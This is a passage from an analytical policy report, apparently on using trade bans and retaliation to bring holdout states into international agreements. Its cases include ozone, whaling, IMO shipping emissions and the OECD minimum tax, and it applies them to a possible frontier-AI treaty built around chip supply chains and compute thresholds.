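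In *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, Eichner and Pethig (2015) modelled two groups of countries that differed in their demand for fuel and their exposure to climate damage. Depending on how unequal the groups were, an embargo on free-riders could be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive.

### When the holdout is the dominant producer

Now suppose the tenth state makes most of the product. Controlling the product brings this state a benefit of 5 instead of 1, at a cost of 12 instead of 4. The other nine states have all joined and stopped trading with it. Joining has a net cost of 7, so the producer is better off joining only if exclusion costs it more than 7. If it loses 0.6 for each party that stops trading with it, exclusion costs 5.4 and it is 1.6 better off outside. If it loses 0.8 for each, exclusion costs 7.2 and it is 0.2 better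 off inside.

The ban hurts the parties more than before because they relied on the producer's goods. If each party loses 3 a year while the ban lasts, together they lose 27 a year to impose a loss of 5.4 or 7.2 on the producer.

This could break up the treaty. Each party gains 9 from the nine states' controls but loses 4 from adopting its own and 3 from the ban, for a net gain of 2. If it left, it would gain 8 from the others' controls, lose 4.8 in trade with them and recover its trade with the producer, for a net gain of 3.2. Every party would therefore rather leave, unless it expected the producer to give in soon. A producer that understands this can wait, even if it loses 7.2 from exclusion. The parties would want to stay only if each lost less than 1.8 from the ban.

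In *US Withdrawal from the Paris Agreement*, Böhringer and Rutherford examined whether China and Europe could use carbon tariffs to force the United States back into the climate agreement after President Trump announced in 2017 that it would leave. They found that if the United States answered with tariffs on all imports, the resulting trade war might well leave it worse off than complying with the agreement would. But the threat of carbon tariffs was not credible, because China in particular would do better to let the United States leave than to fight a trade war.

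### Four conditions

The example and the models suggest that excluding a holdout from trade will make it join if four conditions hold:

1. **The holdout needs the parties' trade more than it values its freedom.** In the example, exclusion has to cost the producer more than 7. Stricter limits raise that figure, as Nordhaus found at $100 a ton.
2. **The parties can bear the ban.** Otherwise the holdout won't believe the threat, or will wait for the parties to give up.
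3. **Customs officers can identify the goods and stop them.** If exclusion would cost the producer 7.2 but 5% of the trade gets through, the cost falls to about 6.8 and the producer stays out.
4. **The holdout can't hit back harder than the parties can stand.** If the ban costs each party 1.5, they all prefer to stay in the treaty. If retaliation adds another 0.5, they would all rather leave.

The history of whaling and the ozone treaty broadly fits these conditions.

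| Condition | American threats over whaling, 1978–1986 | American threats over whaling, from 1988 | Ozone treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The holdout needs the trade | Yes for Japan, which valued American fishing grounds more than whaling | No: Japan had no fishing rights left to lose, and Norway would not give way | Yes for South Korea; much less for China and India, with their large home markets |
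| Those imposing the ban can bear it | Yes for fishing rights; doubtful for a ban on fish imports | Doubtful: presidents declined to ban imports | Yes: they had large markets of their own |
| Officials can stop the goods | Yes | Yes | Yes for refrigerators, less so for the chemicals because of smuggling; no for goods merely made with them |
| The holdout can't hit back harder | Yes: the American economy was far larger | Yes | Yes: the largest markets were already inside |
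| Result | Several countries agreed to stop whaling or join the Commission | Little change | South Korea joined with little or no money; China and India joined after an offer of payment |

The whaling columns are more informative because the results changed while the country making the threats and the size of its economy stayed much the same. The ozone column is weaker support for the theory because Barrett drew on that treaty when developing the theory. However, South Korea's decision suggests that a threat can work for a while even if nobody could carry it out.

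Some statistical evidence also supports the condition that the holdout must need the trade. *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2023), a later version of the study by Abman and colleagues, compared how quickly countries ratified amendments to the ozone treaty. Countries with more regional trade agreements ratified sooner, especially if those agreements had clauses on ozone. The researchers suggest that governments didn't want to endanger what they had gained from freer trade. But these countries had already joined the treaty, and ratifying an amendment is a much smaller step than joining after holding out.

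The United States itself has yielded to a trade threat. It put tariffs on imported steel in 2002, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The European Union then prepared tariffs of its own on politically sensitive goods, such as citrus fruit from Florida, a state that could decide the next presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start in December 2003. Barrett uses this case to show that a credible threat can work without being carried out.

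All four conditions plausibly held. The European tariffs would have hurt people whose votes mattered, cost Europe little, and applied to goods that customs officers could easily recognise. Trade rules also allowed them, so American counter-measures would have been hard to justify. But the United States had accepted those rules and benefited from them, and it had to give up only a tariff. It is much less certain that a similar threat could make it accept limits on an industry it considers vital.

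### Minimum participation and the producer's veto

A trade ban does not help a treaty get past its tipping point. In the original example with ten equal states, a state that joined alone would lose 8.4, so each would wait for the others. A minimum-participation clause removes that risk, so ratifying is never worse than waiting and may be much better. Suppose the treaty and its ban take effect only when eight states have ratified. Until then, a state that has ratified has no obligations and loses no trade. The eighth state to ratify gets 2.8 instead of nothing, and the last two then have a reason to follow, which raises every state's payoff to 6.

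The number of parties needed for the treaty to take effect has to be high enough. With five, each would get −2, and states would again hold back. The trade ban would still be needed even if the treaty required all ten. Any refusal would then deprive everyone of the 6, but the other nine could still get 5 each by going ahead without the state that refused. They would be tempted to renegotiate that requirement, and a state that expected this could refuse and benefit from the treaty without joining.

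A minimum-participation clause, which makes a treaty's limits take effect only if enough countries join, works best together with a trade ban. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had such a clause but no trade ban, and Barrett judges that the clause did little to change what countries did.

Counting states makes sense only if they are roughly equal. If one of ten states makes 60% of the product, a treaty among the other nine covers only 40% of it, and they may not want to bind themselves for so little. They can protect themselves by having the treaty take effect only once states that account for, say, two-thirds of production have ratified it. But then the treaty can't start without the dominant producer, which can block it by not ratifying or demand weaker limits in exchange for ratifying. The ozone treaty's threshold of two-thirds of consumption gave the United States almost this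 much power.

When one large state refuses to join, the others can also gain bargaining power. Kyoto needed ratification by countries with at least 55% of the industrialised world's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions, and the United States had more than a third. After it pulled out, the treaty could not take effect if more than a few of the other large emitters stayed out. Canada and Japan then refused to ratify without generous credit for the carbon their forests absorbed. Barrett attributes this to their fear of leakage to the United States, but the threshold made their demands hard to refuse, and the treaty survived with weaker limits.

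The nine smaller states could avoid the dominant producer's veto by having the treaty take effect once enough states have joined, whatever their share of production. The treaty could then start without the producer, but each smaller state would lose 3 a year from the trade ban and would be better off leaving. Postponing the ban until the producer joined would prevent that loss, but it would also remove the producer's reason to join and the smaller states' reason to stay.

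## Whether a trade ban against non-parties could work for frontier AI

Article 4 of the ozone treaty stopped parties from buying the controlled chemicals from non-parties and later from selling to them. A treaty on frontier AI could copy both measures. An import ban would keep American models, and services that use them, out of the parties' markets. An export ban would be a form of input control, influencing what American AI companies make by withholding the machines, materials, memory and finished chips they need from abroad. The export ban looks like the stronger measure, because American developers could survive without many of their foreign customers but couldn't get enough new chips without foreign factories.

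### Shutting out American models

The simplest import ban would bar companies and public bodies in member countries from paying for frontier models from non-parties. Customers usually reach these models over the internet, so there would be nothing to stop at the border, but regulators could check contracts and payment records. Individuals could get around the ban with a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, though most businesses would probably comply.

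A rough estimate of American developers' losses can start from Kratsios's figure that over three quarters of the users of leading American platforms live abroad. Those users' share of revenue is probably smaller, because many live in poorer countries or pay nothing. Microsoft and Alphabet earn about half of their total revenue outside the United States, so a third to a half is a reasonable guess for the foreign share of AI revenue. If that share is 40% and the parties account for half of it, a ban would cost American developers 20% of their revenue. China's membership would add little to the loss, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell their models there.

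Losing 20% of sales would hurt developers only briefly in a fast-growing industry. Sales elsewhere would have to grow by a quarter to make up the loss, which would take about four months if they doubled every year. AI chips have also been scarce, so developers could use the computing power that had served European customers to serve American ones or train the next model. If they used it for training, the ban would slightly speed up the development it was meant to restrain.

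How much the parties would lose from a ban depends on the substitutes for American models. A company that switched from the best American model to the best open-weight one, which would almost certainly be Chinese, would fall four to ten months behind, depending on the test. Many businesses could accept that lag. Europe's alternative is Mistral, a French developer that also publishes open-weight models but attracts much less attention than its Chinese rivals.

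This assumes that the parties could still use Chinese models. China has not signed the Call for Control, and if it stayed out of the treaty too, a ban on models from all non-parties would leave the parties with Mistral and a handful of others. They could exempt open-weight models, but they would then admit models from developers with no duty to test them while excluding models from American companies that do test theirs.

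The US order of June 2026 cut Europeans off from Anthropic's most capable models for nearly three weeks (Casteels, 2026, *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*). The interruption is a poor guide to how much a full ban would harm them, because the order didn't apply to OpenAI or Google.

### Cloud services and software

A ban that covered only access to models would be easy to avoid. A European company could rent American chips through a cloud service and run a model there, or buy office software that sends its users' text to an American model in the background.

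Extending the ban to cloud services would harm the parties far more. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell roughly 70% of the cloud computing that Europeans buy, and most of it has nothing to do with frontier AI. Hospitals use it to store patient records, and companies use it to run payroll. The parties would also lose some of the hardware they would need to run substitutes for the American services. Europe 2031 puts Europe's share of the world's AI compute at roughly 5%, and part of that belongs to American companies.

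Software built on American models is the equivalent of the refrigerators and aerosols that contained CFCs. The parties could draw up a list of products, as the ozone treaty did, and require sellers to state which model each one uses. Many sellers could switch to another model for the European version. But developers can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. In 2025, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this with OpenAI's models. Regulators would have to decide whether a Chinese model that had learned from an American one counted as American, and they would have trouble proving that it had learned from one.

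The European Union's anti-coercion instrument, a 2023 law, could support some of these measures. It lets the EU restrict trade with a government that puts economic pressure on a member state. European leaders debated using it in January 2026, when the Trump administration threatened tariffs over Greenland, and it could hit American technology firms, according to *How the EU's trade 'bazooka' could hit the US tech sector* (2026). But because declining to join a treaty is not coercion, the EU could use the instrument only if Washington punished, or threatened to punish, member states for joining.

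The parties could soften the ban by copying the ozone treaty's exemption for non-parties that meet its limits. The AI exemption could apply to companies, so that any developer that passed the treaty's tests could sell to the parties even if its government had not joined. This would protect the parties' access to American models, but it would also remove most of the pressure on Washington to join.

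### Goods merely made with AI

Goods made with AI are at least as hard to identify as electronics cleaned with CFCs, which the ozone treaty's parties decided not to ban. A drug has the same molecules whether a chemist or a model proposed them, and a bridge doesn't show who checked its load calculations. Text and code are slightly easier to identify, because developers can add a statistical pattern called a watermark to a model's output. But editing can remove the watermark, and developers in a non-party would have no duty to add it.

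Officials could ask manufacturers for records instead of testing the goods. The EU's carbon border charge works partly this way, since importers report the emissions from making a product. A steel mill's energy use shows up in fuel bills and meter readings, but an engineer can consult a model on a private account and leave the employer with no record. Inspectors from the parties would also need the US government's permission to check an American factory's records.

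The rule would also need a limit on how much AI use it allowed. So many companies now use AI for something that a strict limit would cover most American exports. The parties might as well put a tariff on everything from the United States, as Nordhaus proposed for climate policy to avoid having to trace the carbon in each product. Such a tariff would affect industries that employ more voters than AI developers do, but it would also start the trade war that Nordhaus's model assumes will not happen.

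### Foreign inputs for American chips

American companies such as Nvidia and Google design most of the world's AI chips, but they rely on four allies to make them. The market shares below are rough figures for the mid-2020s, and the times are estimates of how soon American developers would notice a cut-off.

| Input | Share of the world market | Time before a cut-off bites | What weakens the threat |
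|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch lithography machines | all of the most advanced kind | a year or more; less if servicing also stops | American parts and export rules; installed machines keep working |
| Japanese materials and tools | about 90% of photoresists | a few months | buyers look for other suppliers; reliance on US defence |
| South Korean memory | about 80% of the kind AI chips use | a few months | an American competitor; reliance on US defence and licences |
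| Taiwanese fabrication | about 90% of the most advanced chips | a few months | American chip designs and tools; reliance on US protection against China |

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Chipmakers use ASML machines of all generations to produce roughly 90% of the world's semiconductors, according to *Tech War 2.0* (2025), a study from the European Union's security research institute, EUISS. A ban on exporting EUV machines would be fairly easy to enforce because they are few and enormous. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML in 2026 that one might have reached China despite an existing ban. ASML denied it and said it could account for every installed machine through remote telemetry.

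A Dutch ban on exporting ASML's chipmaking machines to the United States would do little to restrict the US supply of AI chips, because most of Nvidia's chips are made in TSMC's factories in Taiwan. The Netherlands would have to cut off Taiwan too, and TSMC is ASML's largest customer. Even then, TSMC would keep making chips with the machines it already has. Europe 2031 estimates that AI compute is growing about 2.2-fold a year and expects that to slow to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because EUV machines are scarce. Fewer new machines would slow this growth further but would not reduce existing computing power. Refusing to service installed machines would work faster, but it would hurt every customer of those factories, including European ones.

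The United States also controls the supply of a component ASML needs. An ASML division in San Diego builds the light source for every EUV machine, so ASML couldn't complete a machine for anyone if the US government blocked exports of the light sources. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, the US government even claims control over goods that foreigners make abroad with American technology. The Netherlands has no comparable power. ASML would also be risking nearly all its sales, since Casteels notes that less than 1% of its revenue of more than €32 billion in 2025 came from Europe.

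Japan could act faster. Its companies make most of the world's photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals that coat a silicon wafer before printing, and these spoil within months, so factories can't keep large stocks. Japan has already used this kind of power against an ally. In July 2019 it tightened controls on exports of photoresists and two other materials to South Korea, whose courts had ordered Japanese companies to compensate wartime forced labourers. Japan denied retaliating and continued to grant licences. Korean factories kept running, and Korean companies invested in other suppliers. Japan lifted the controls in 2023, after Korea's government offered to pay the compensation from a Korean fund. The controls may have contributed to that offer, but it came only after nearly four years and a change of president in Korea.

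South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Micron, an American company, makes the rest and could expand, though not quickly. The two Korean companies also have large factories in China that need American permission to bring in equipment, so the United States could retaliate without restricting their sales in the American market.

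Taiwan could do the most damage with a trade ban, but it is the least likely to try because it relies on American weapons and political support against China, which claims the island. It is also not a member of the United Nations, so it probably couldn't join a UN treaty on AI, especially one that included China. The parties would therefore have to ask Taiwan to restrict trade with its own protector under a treaty they had not let it join.

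### How long American developers could hold out

If all four suppliers stopped deliveries anyway, the United States would keep the chips it already has. Epoch AI's figures imply that about 14 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in the United States, while the five leading developers were using a total of about 6 million. American companies could therefore more than double the compute for frontier AI by moving chips from other work, such as advertising systems. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, and at that pace the added compute would replace about nine months of growth. Moving the chips would be expensive because the other work earns money, and not all of them would be suitable.

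Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues persuasively against relying on old stock, because chips improve so quickly that a company without the newest generation soon falls behind its competitors. If every new chip went to the parties, and world stocks kept tripling each year, the parties' share would match the American share in about four months.

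But Belfield's argument works only if the competitors keep getting new chips. The parties couldn't make Nvidia's or Google's chips without American designs, and the factories in Taiwan and Korea also depend on American software and machines. If the United States withheld its designs, software and machines in return, production of the best chips would stop for everyone, and about 72% of the world's AI compute would still be in the United States. China would gain most because, although its chips are less efficient, it is building a supply chain that doesn't depend on the West.

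Such a freeze would slow new construction almost everywhere, so it might still appeal to governments that cared more about slowing AI than about getting the United States to sign. Those governments would also have to accept a shortage of advanced chips for phones, cars and hospitals, since the same factories make those chips.

### Pax Silica and the suppliers' loyalties

Washington has meanwhile been drawing the same four suppliers closer through Pax Silica, a group it leads. Japan and South Korea were among the seven countries that signed its founding declaration on 12 December 2025, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025). The Netherlands, Germany and the European Union followed in June 2026. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026) reported that Taiwan takes part without having signed and has issued a joint statement with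 the United States on the declaration.

Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance* notes that the signatures are non-binding, so Pax Silica doesn't legally prevent a member from withholding its exports. But membership gives countries practical reasons not to. A member that cut off the United States would be abandoning the group's stated purpose of keeping AI supplies in "trusted hands", and it could lose the benefits of membership. At the June summit, American officials presented PaxPass, a system for faster customs clearance of trusted shipments, backed by $50 million in American aid. The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (2026) lists financing for AI and high-tech jobs among its reasons for joining.

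The Dutch still resist some American export controls despite joining the US chip pact. In the week they signed, they were lobbying Washington against the MATCH Act, a bill aimed largely at ASML's sales to China, according to *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The bill would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to bring their export controls into line with American ones. If they refused, Washington would extend its own controls to any machine with even one American part. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" in early December, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online.

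The dispute has produced the closest thing so far to a government threat. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026) reports that in November the Dutch trade minister said that if the bill became law, the Netherlands would work with the EU to limit its effects and would consider countermeasures. The minister didn't specify the countermeasures. Since the aim was to protect ASML's sales to China, the Dutch government is unlikely to volunteer to restrict the company's sales to other countries.

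No government appears to have proposed withholding chipmaking inputs to bring the United States into an AI agreement. Several authors do treat these inputs as leverage, but to get Europe a better deal within its alliance with the United States. van der Lugt (2024), in *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, wants American pressure on ASML to be treated as a European matter instead of a Dutch one. Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk, of the think tank Bruegel, argue that Washington's need for Dutch cooperation against China gives Europe some power over the United States. *Europe 2031* describes a future in which Europe uses its place in the supply chain to obtain more American chips.

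Casteels replies to Poitiers and Schenk that "Europe" can't use ASML in this way, because national governments control exports and Washington prefers to deal with them one at a time. Every Dutch restriction on ASML so far has followed American pressure. ASML is also a private company with its own interests. In *The Limits of Leverage*, guywj points out that Western governments have little experience persuading their most successful companies to serve as weapons, and that doing so could make the companies less competitive in the long run. Customers who had lost access once would pay a lot to avoid needing ASML again.

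### Proposals to deny chips to non-participants

The best-known proposals for chip denial use the same supply chain with the United States on the inside. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement takes its model from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which parties may export nuclear material only to states that accept safeguards. An international AI agency would check whether each country regulates frontier AI properly. Participating states would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that passed. Belfield would get there in stages:

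1. Chipmakers and large buyers report every transfer of an advanced AI chip to a registry.
2. Auditors trace who is responsible for each chip and make random checks.
3. Manufacturers build in security features, for instance to confirm a chip's location or shut it down if someone diverts it.
4. Participating states withhold new chips from any country that doesn't meet the agency's standards.

The design includes American participation at every stage. Belfield builds on the existing US-led export controls and counts the United States among the five states that control the supply chain. The registry could begin with reports from TSMC and five American companies: Nvidia, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Without US cooperation, the registry would show chips leaving a factory in Taiwan but not where they went after reaching an American buyer.

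Belfield also expects countries to join because none would want a "compute haven" nearby, a country that attracts AI developers by leaving them unregulated, much as a tax haven attracts money. That is a plausible reason for the United States and its allies to refuse chips to a small state. But if the United States stayed out, it would be the compute haven, and it already has most of the world's compute.

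*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify whole jurisdictions, not individual companies or models, as meeting its standards. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains "embody AI" from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also stop exporting specialised hardware, such as chips, to them. Governments would have a reason to supervise their developers properly, because a country could lose its certificate over one reckless company.

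The scheme doesn't make American membership a formal condition, so a group of other states could start it. But its sanctions would be hard to enforce against the United States. The import ban covers goods made with AI, so inspectors would have to trace AI use inside a country that refused to admit them. The hardware ban would need Taiwan and the other suppliers to act against the country that designs the hardware. Aviation, one of the scheme's models, also shows how much a large market helps with enforcement. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other countries meet international safety standards and restricts flights by airlines from those that don't. Foreign governments take these assessments seriously because their airlines want to fly to the United States.

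Both schemes could work quite well against a small country, even a rich one, that wanted to host unregulated developers. They are of little use against the United States, and without American participation they would also be less effective against the small country, which could then buy its chips from Nvidia.

### Algorithmic progress and the limits of chip control

Even a complete cut-off would do less than it once might have, because developers keep getting more out of each chip. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet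 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier in future without ever exceeding that figure in a single training run.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations is a small amount of computing for a large laboratory. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. If a developer gets 40% of that in practice, the run needs about 32,000 H100s for three months. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025, almost 40 times as many.

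Kaplan was arguing against an OpenAI proposal to base limits on how well a model predicts text before its later training, so the article isn't a neutral survey. But outside estimates also show rapid progress. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated an annual reduction of 16 to 60 times, based on the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025. The larger figures describe how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls, not how fast the frontier moves. The run that needed 32,000 H100s would need about 5,400 a year later at the sixfold rate, or about 540 at the 60-fold rate.

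Belfield anticipated the problem, writing that large algorithmic improvements would greatly weaken the case for the agreement. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure bad news for any agreement that relies on monitoring compute. The user Vladimir Nesov replied that because the disclosure refers only to "most" Claude models, the strongest could have used more than 10²⁶ operations, and that what matters is how much compute dangerous capabilities need.

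Low thresholds for oversight would stay effective a little longer. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that most proposals for international agreements set their thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations. Trager and colleagues set theirs at 10²⁴, a hundredth of what a model trained with 10²⁶ operations takes today. At Epoch AI's rate, a developer could match that model while staying below the 10²⁴ threshold in about two and a half years, or in little more than one year at MIRI's highest rate. The parties could keep lowering the threshold, but it would apply only within their own territory.

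Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Better algorithms come from experiments, which need chips, as do synthetic training data and the later stages of training. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the speed of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this model, if a laboratory's research compute stayed level for a year instead of tripling, with the same labour, its progress at the end of that year would be about 39% slower than with the tripling. The true effect might be larger, because "labour" in this model includes AI agents, which also run on chips. The exponents are one researcher's assumption, but they give an idea of how much a cut-off could slow a laboratory.

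Withholding chips could therefore slow American laboratories' search for new capabilities, but it would do much less to stop them from reproducing capabilities they already had. A Dutch ban on new machines might take a year or more to reduce the supply of chips. By then, at Epoch AI's rate, an American developer could match today's best models with a sixth of the compute.

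## When the absent state punishes those who take part

A state outside a regime can retaliate against states that join or apply it by penalising their governments, companies or individual officials. In 2025 the United States threatened to retaliate over a carbon price for ships and a minimum tax on corporate profits, both of which would have applied to American companies without American consent. The United States belonged to the organisations that ran both schemes, so it was rejecting particular rules rather than whole institutions.

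### A carbon price whatever the flag

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the UN agency that regulates shipping. In April 2025 its members approved the Net-Zero Framework, a draft amendment to MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. Its two main elements are a global fuel standard and a price on greenhouse gas emissions (IMO, 2025). The framework would cover oceangoing ships over 5,000 gross tonnage, which account for more than 85% of the sector's emissions, according to the IMO. The draft text leaves out ships that sail only in their own country's waters (REMPEC, 2025).

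Under the charge described by Gabbatiss (2025) in *Q&A*, each ship would have two targets for cutting its emissions per unit of energy. The easier target rises from a 4% cut in 2028 to 30% in 2035, and the harder one from 17% to 43%. Owners would pay $380 for each ton by which they missed the easier target and $100 for each ton between the two. The owner of a ship that emitted 100,000 tons in 2028 and had made no cut would owe $2.82 million (4,000 tons at $380 and 13,000 tons at $100), or about $28 per ton emitted. At the 2035 targets and the same prices, the bill would be $12.7 million.

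Even if the United States had refused the amendment, an American ship calling at Rotterdam or Singapore would have faced the same rules as a Danish one. MARPOL treats a state that rejects an amendment as a non-party for that amendment, and under the port inspection procedures reproduced by RISK4SEA, ships of non-parties get "no more favourable treatment" than others. Norway's objection to the whaling moratorium, by contrast, exempted its whalers completely, because they never had to enter another country's port.

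The framework also depended little on American ships, since Gabbatiss notes that the United States is not one of the biggest players in international shipping. If coverage and legal reach were enough to make a regime work without the United States, this one should have succeeded.

### Penalties for a vote

The American delegation walked out midway through the April talks and urged others to follow, but the members approved the framework by 63 votes to 16. On 12 August, Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*, called the framework a "global carbon tax on Americans" that would benefit China. The four cabinet members warned that they would "not hesitate to retaliate" if other countries did not help them oppose it.

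The United States issued a second statement on 10 October, a week before the expected vote, threatening any country that voted in favour, according to the Sabin Center's *State Department Blocks Global Carbon Tax from International Maritime Organization*. ENGINE's *US renews threat against IMO states backing Net-Zero Framework* lists the possible penalties as port fees on those countries' ships, visa restrictions on their crews, penalties in government contracts and sanctions on officials. S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025) reported that the statement also mentioned shutting ships out of American ports.

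Some threats seem to have been personal. Nine diplomats described the US campaign against the net-zero shipping deal to Friedman, Bearak and Smialek, in *Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure*. One European diplomat said that American officials had told a Jamaican negotiator he would never be able to visit the United States again, and had warned the Philippines that its sailors could lose the right to land at American ports. The US government denied making personal threats or intimidating anyone, but acknowledged derailing the deal. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said he had spoken with officials in about 20 countries. According to Ships & Ports' *U.S. Threatens Tariffs to Torpedo IMO's Net-Zero Shipping Deal*, the Netherlands confirmed a direct warning of economic retaliation, so not all the pressure fell on small states.

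These threats work because a state bears the whole penalty for its vote but rarely decides the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the framework is worth $50 million to an island state, that its vote has a one in 50 chance of being decisive, and that voting yes will cost it $5 million in penalties. The expected benefit of voting yes is only $1 million, less than the penalty, so the state does better not to, even though it would pay $5 million to secure the framework. A roll-call vote, which the IMO used in October, also lets Washington see whom to punish.

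### The October vote and its causes

On 17 October 2025, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the meeting for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. S&P Global reported that China, India and Panama, which had voted for the framework in April, now voted for delay, while Japan, Greece and Cyprus moved from support to abstention. By abstaining, Greece and Cyprus broke with a position that EU members had agreed in advance.

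Adjournment needed only a simple majority, but adoption needed two-thirds, or 72 votes if all 108 eligible states voted, according to Biofuels Digest's *US draws battle lines over IMO net-zero vote*. With 63 votes in favour, 32 against would have blocked adoption, so the United States and its allies had to double the April opposition, not win a majority. In *IMO's MEPC's Extraordinary Session and the delay of the Net-Zero Framework*, Kühl (2025) thinks that an immediate vote on adoption would probably have failed and that the delay at least kept the framework alive.

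Oil exporters had their own reasons to oppose the framework, and Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates had voted against it in April, before either joint statement. Other developing countries had worried for years that a charge on shipping would make their exports and food imports more expensive. These objections explain the 16 votes against the framework in April, but they do not explain the shift by October well, because the text had not changed since 63 states approved it.

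Researchers at University College London (UCL) first treated the changed votes as evidence that the threats had worked, in an analysis reprinted in India Shipping News' *Adoption of the IMO NZF delayed*. In their fuller account, in India Shipping News' *Post-mortem on IMO's Net Zero Framework discussions*, they still called American and Saudi pressure central but said the causes were hard to separate. Some delegates told Argus, in *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025), that "outside pressures" had mattered more than concerns about the text.

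The threats explain some countries' decisions better than others'. A Caribbean government that depends on American visitors and visas has obvious reasons to give way. China has far more power to retaliate, but may have preferred not to use it over shipping while it was negotiating with Washington over trade. Greece has one of the world's largest merchant fleets, so its government had to consider its shipowners' costs as well as American port fees. A State Department official told Friedman and colleagues that the campaign had helped countries with existing reservations to vote against the deal. That description is self-serving but probably true of some of them. A vote to adjourn also suited undecided governments, because they could please Washington without formally rejecting a climate policy they had approved.

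### The talks resume

The next full meeting, from 27 April to 1 May 2026, provides a rough test, since no vote on adoption was imminent. *The IMO pendulum swings back towards the Net Zero Framework* (UCL Shipping and Oceans Research Group, 2026) counted 59 states that accepted the original text as the basis for further work. Five of them had voted for adjournment, and ten had abstained or taken no position. Only two states had moved the other way. The main rival proposal, from Argentina and others, had no carbon price and drew 24 supporters, while a Japanese alternative drew seven.

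| Meeting | For the framework | Against it, or for an alternative | Supporters' share of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, vote to approve | 63 | 16 | 80% |
| October 2025, vote on delay | 49 (against delay) | 57 (for delay) | 46% |
| April–May 2026, statements | 59 | about 31 | about 66% |

The recovery suggests that several governments had voted contrary to their own view of the text in October. But supporting a basis for further talks is easier than voting for a binding charge, and 66% is still just short of the two-thirds needed for adoption.

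In September the framework survived a push by the United States and several oil producers to weaken it, Schuler (2026) reported in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*. But by late November the opponents had prevented a conclusion. Most states that spoke still backed the original design, but the working group produced no agreed text, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026). Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reported that several delegations had also begun to argue that MARPOL's rules on air pollution could not include compulsory payments.

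The IMO never reconvened the adjourned session. On 4 December 2026, its members approved an outline for a weaker replacement. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), one target would replace the two, at least at first, but the outline doesn't set the level of that target or the date when it would split in two. Shipowners could also invest in projects to cut emissions instead of paying into a common fund, an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. A company might profit from missing its target, because those investments could earn a return.

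The new rules would take effect in 2029, and the first compliance period would start in January 2030, according to Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*. Negotiations on the legal text are due in April 2027. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to hold a vote, saying that forcing one could complicate implementing the rules later. According to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026), Tuvalu's transport minister, Simon Kofe, said his country might go to the International Court of Justice instead.

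Saudi Arabia and other producers shaped the replacement during the year that American pressure had given them, and the threats made in 2025 do not explain its details. European rules for ships calling at European ports remain in force and also apply regardless of flag, but they do not cover voyages elsewhere in the world.

### A minimum tax with a backstop

In October 2021 more than 130 countries, negotiating through the OECD, agreed that multinational groups with annual revenue of €750 million or more should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in each country where they operate. President Biden's administration supported the agreement, but Congress never put it into American law.

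The agreement gives governments three chances to collect the missing tax, in this order:

1. The country where the company earns the profit can raise its own tax on that profit to 15%.
2. If it doesn't, the parent company's home state can collect the difference.
3. If the home state doesn't either, other countries where the group has subsidiaries can collect it under the undertaxed profits rule.

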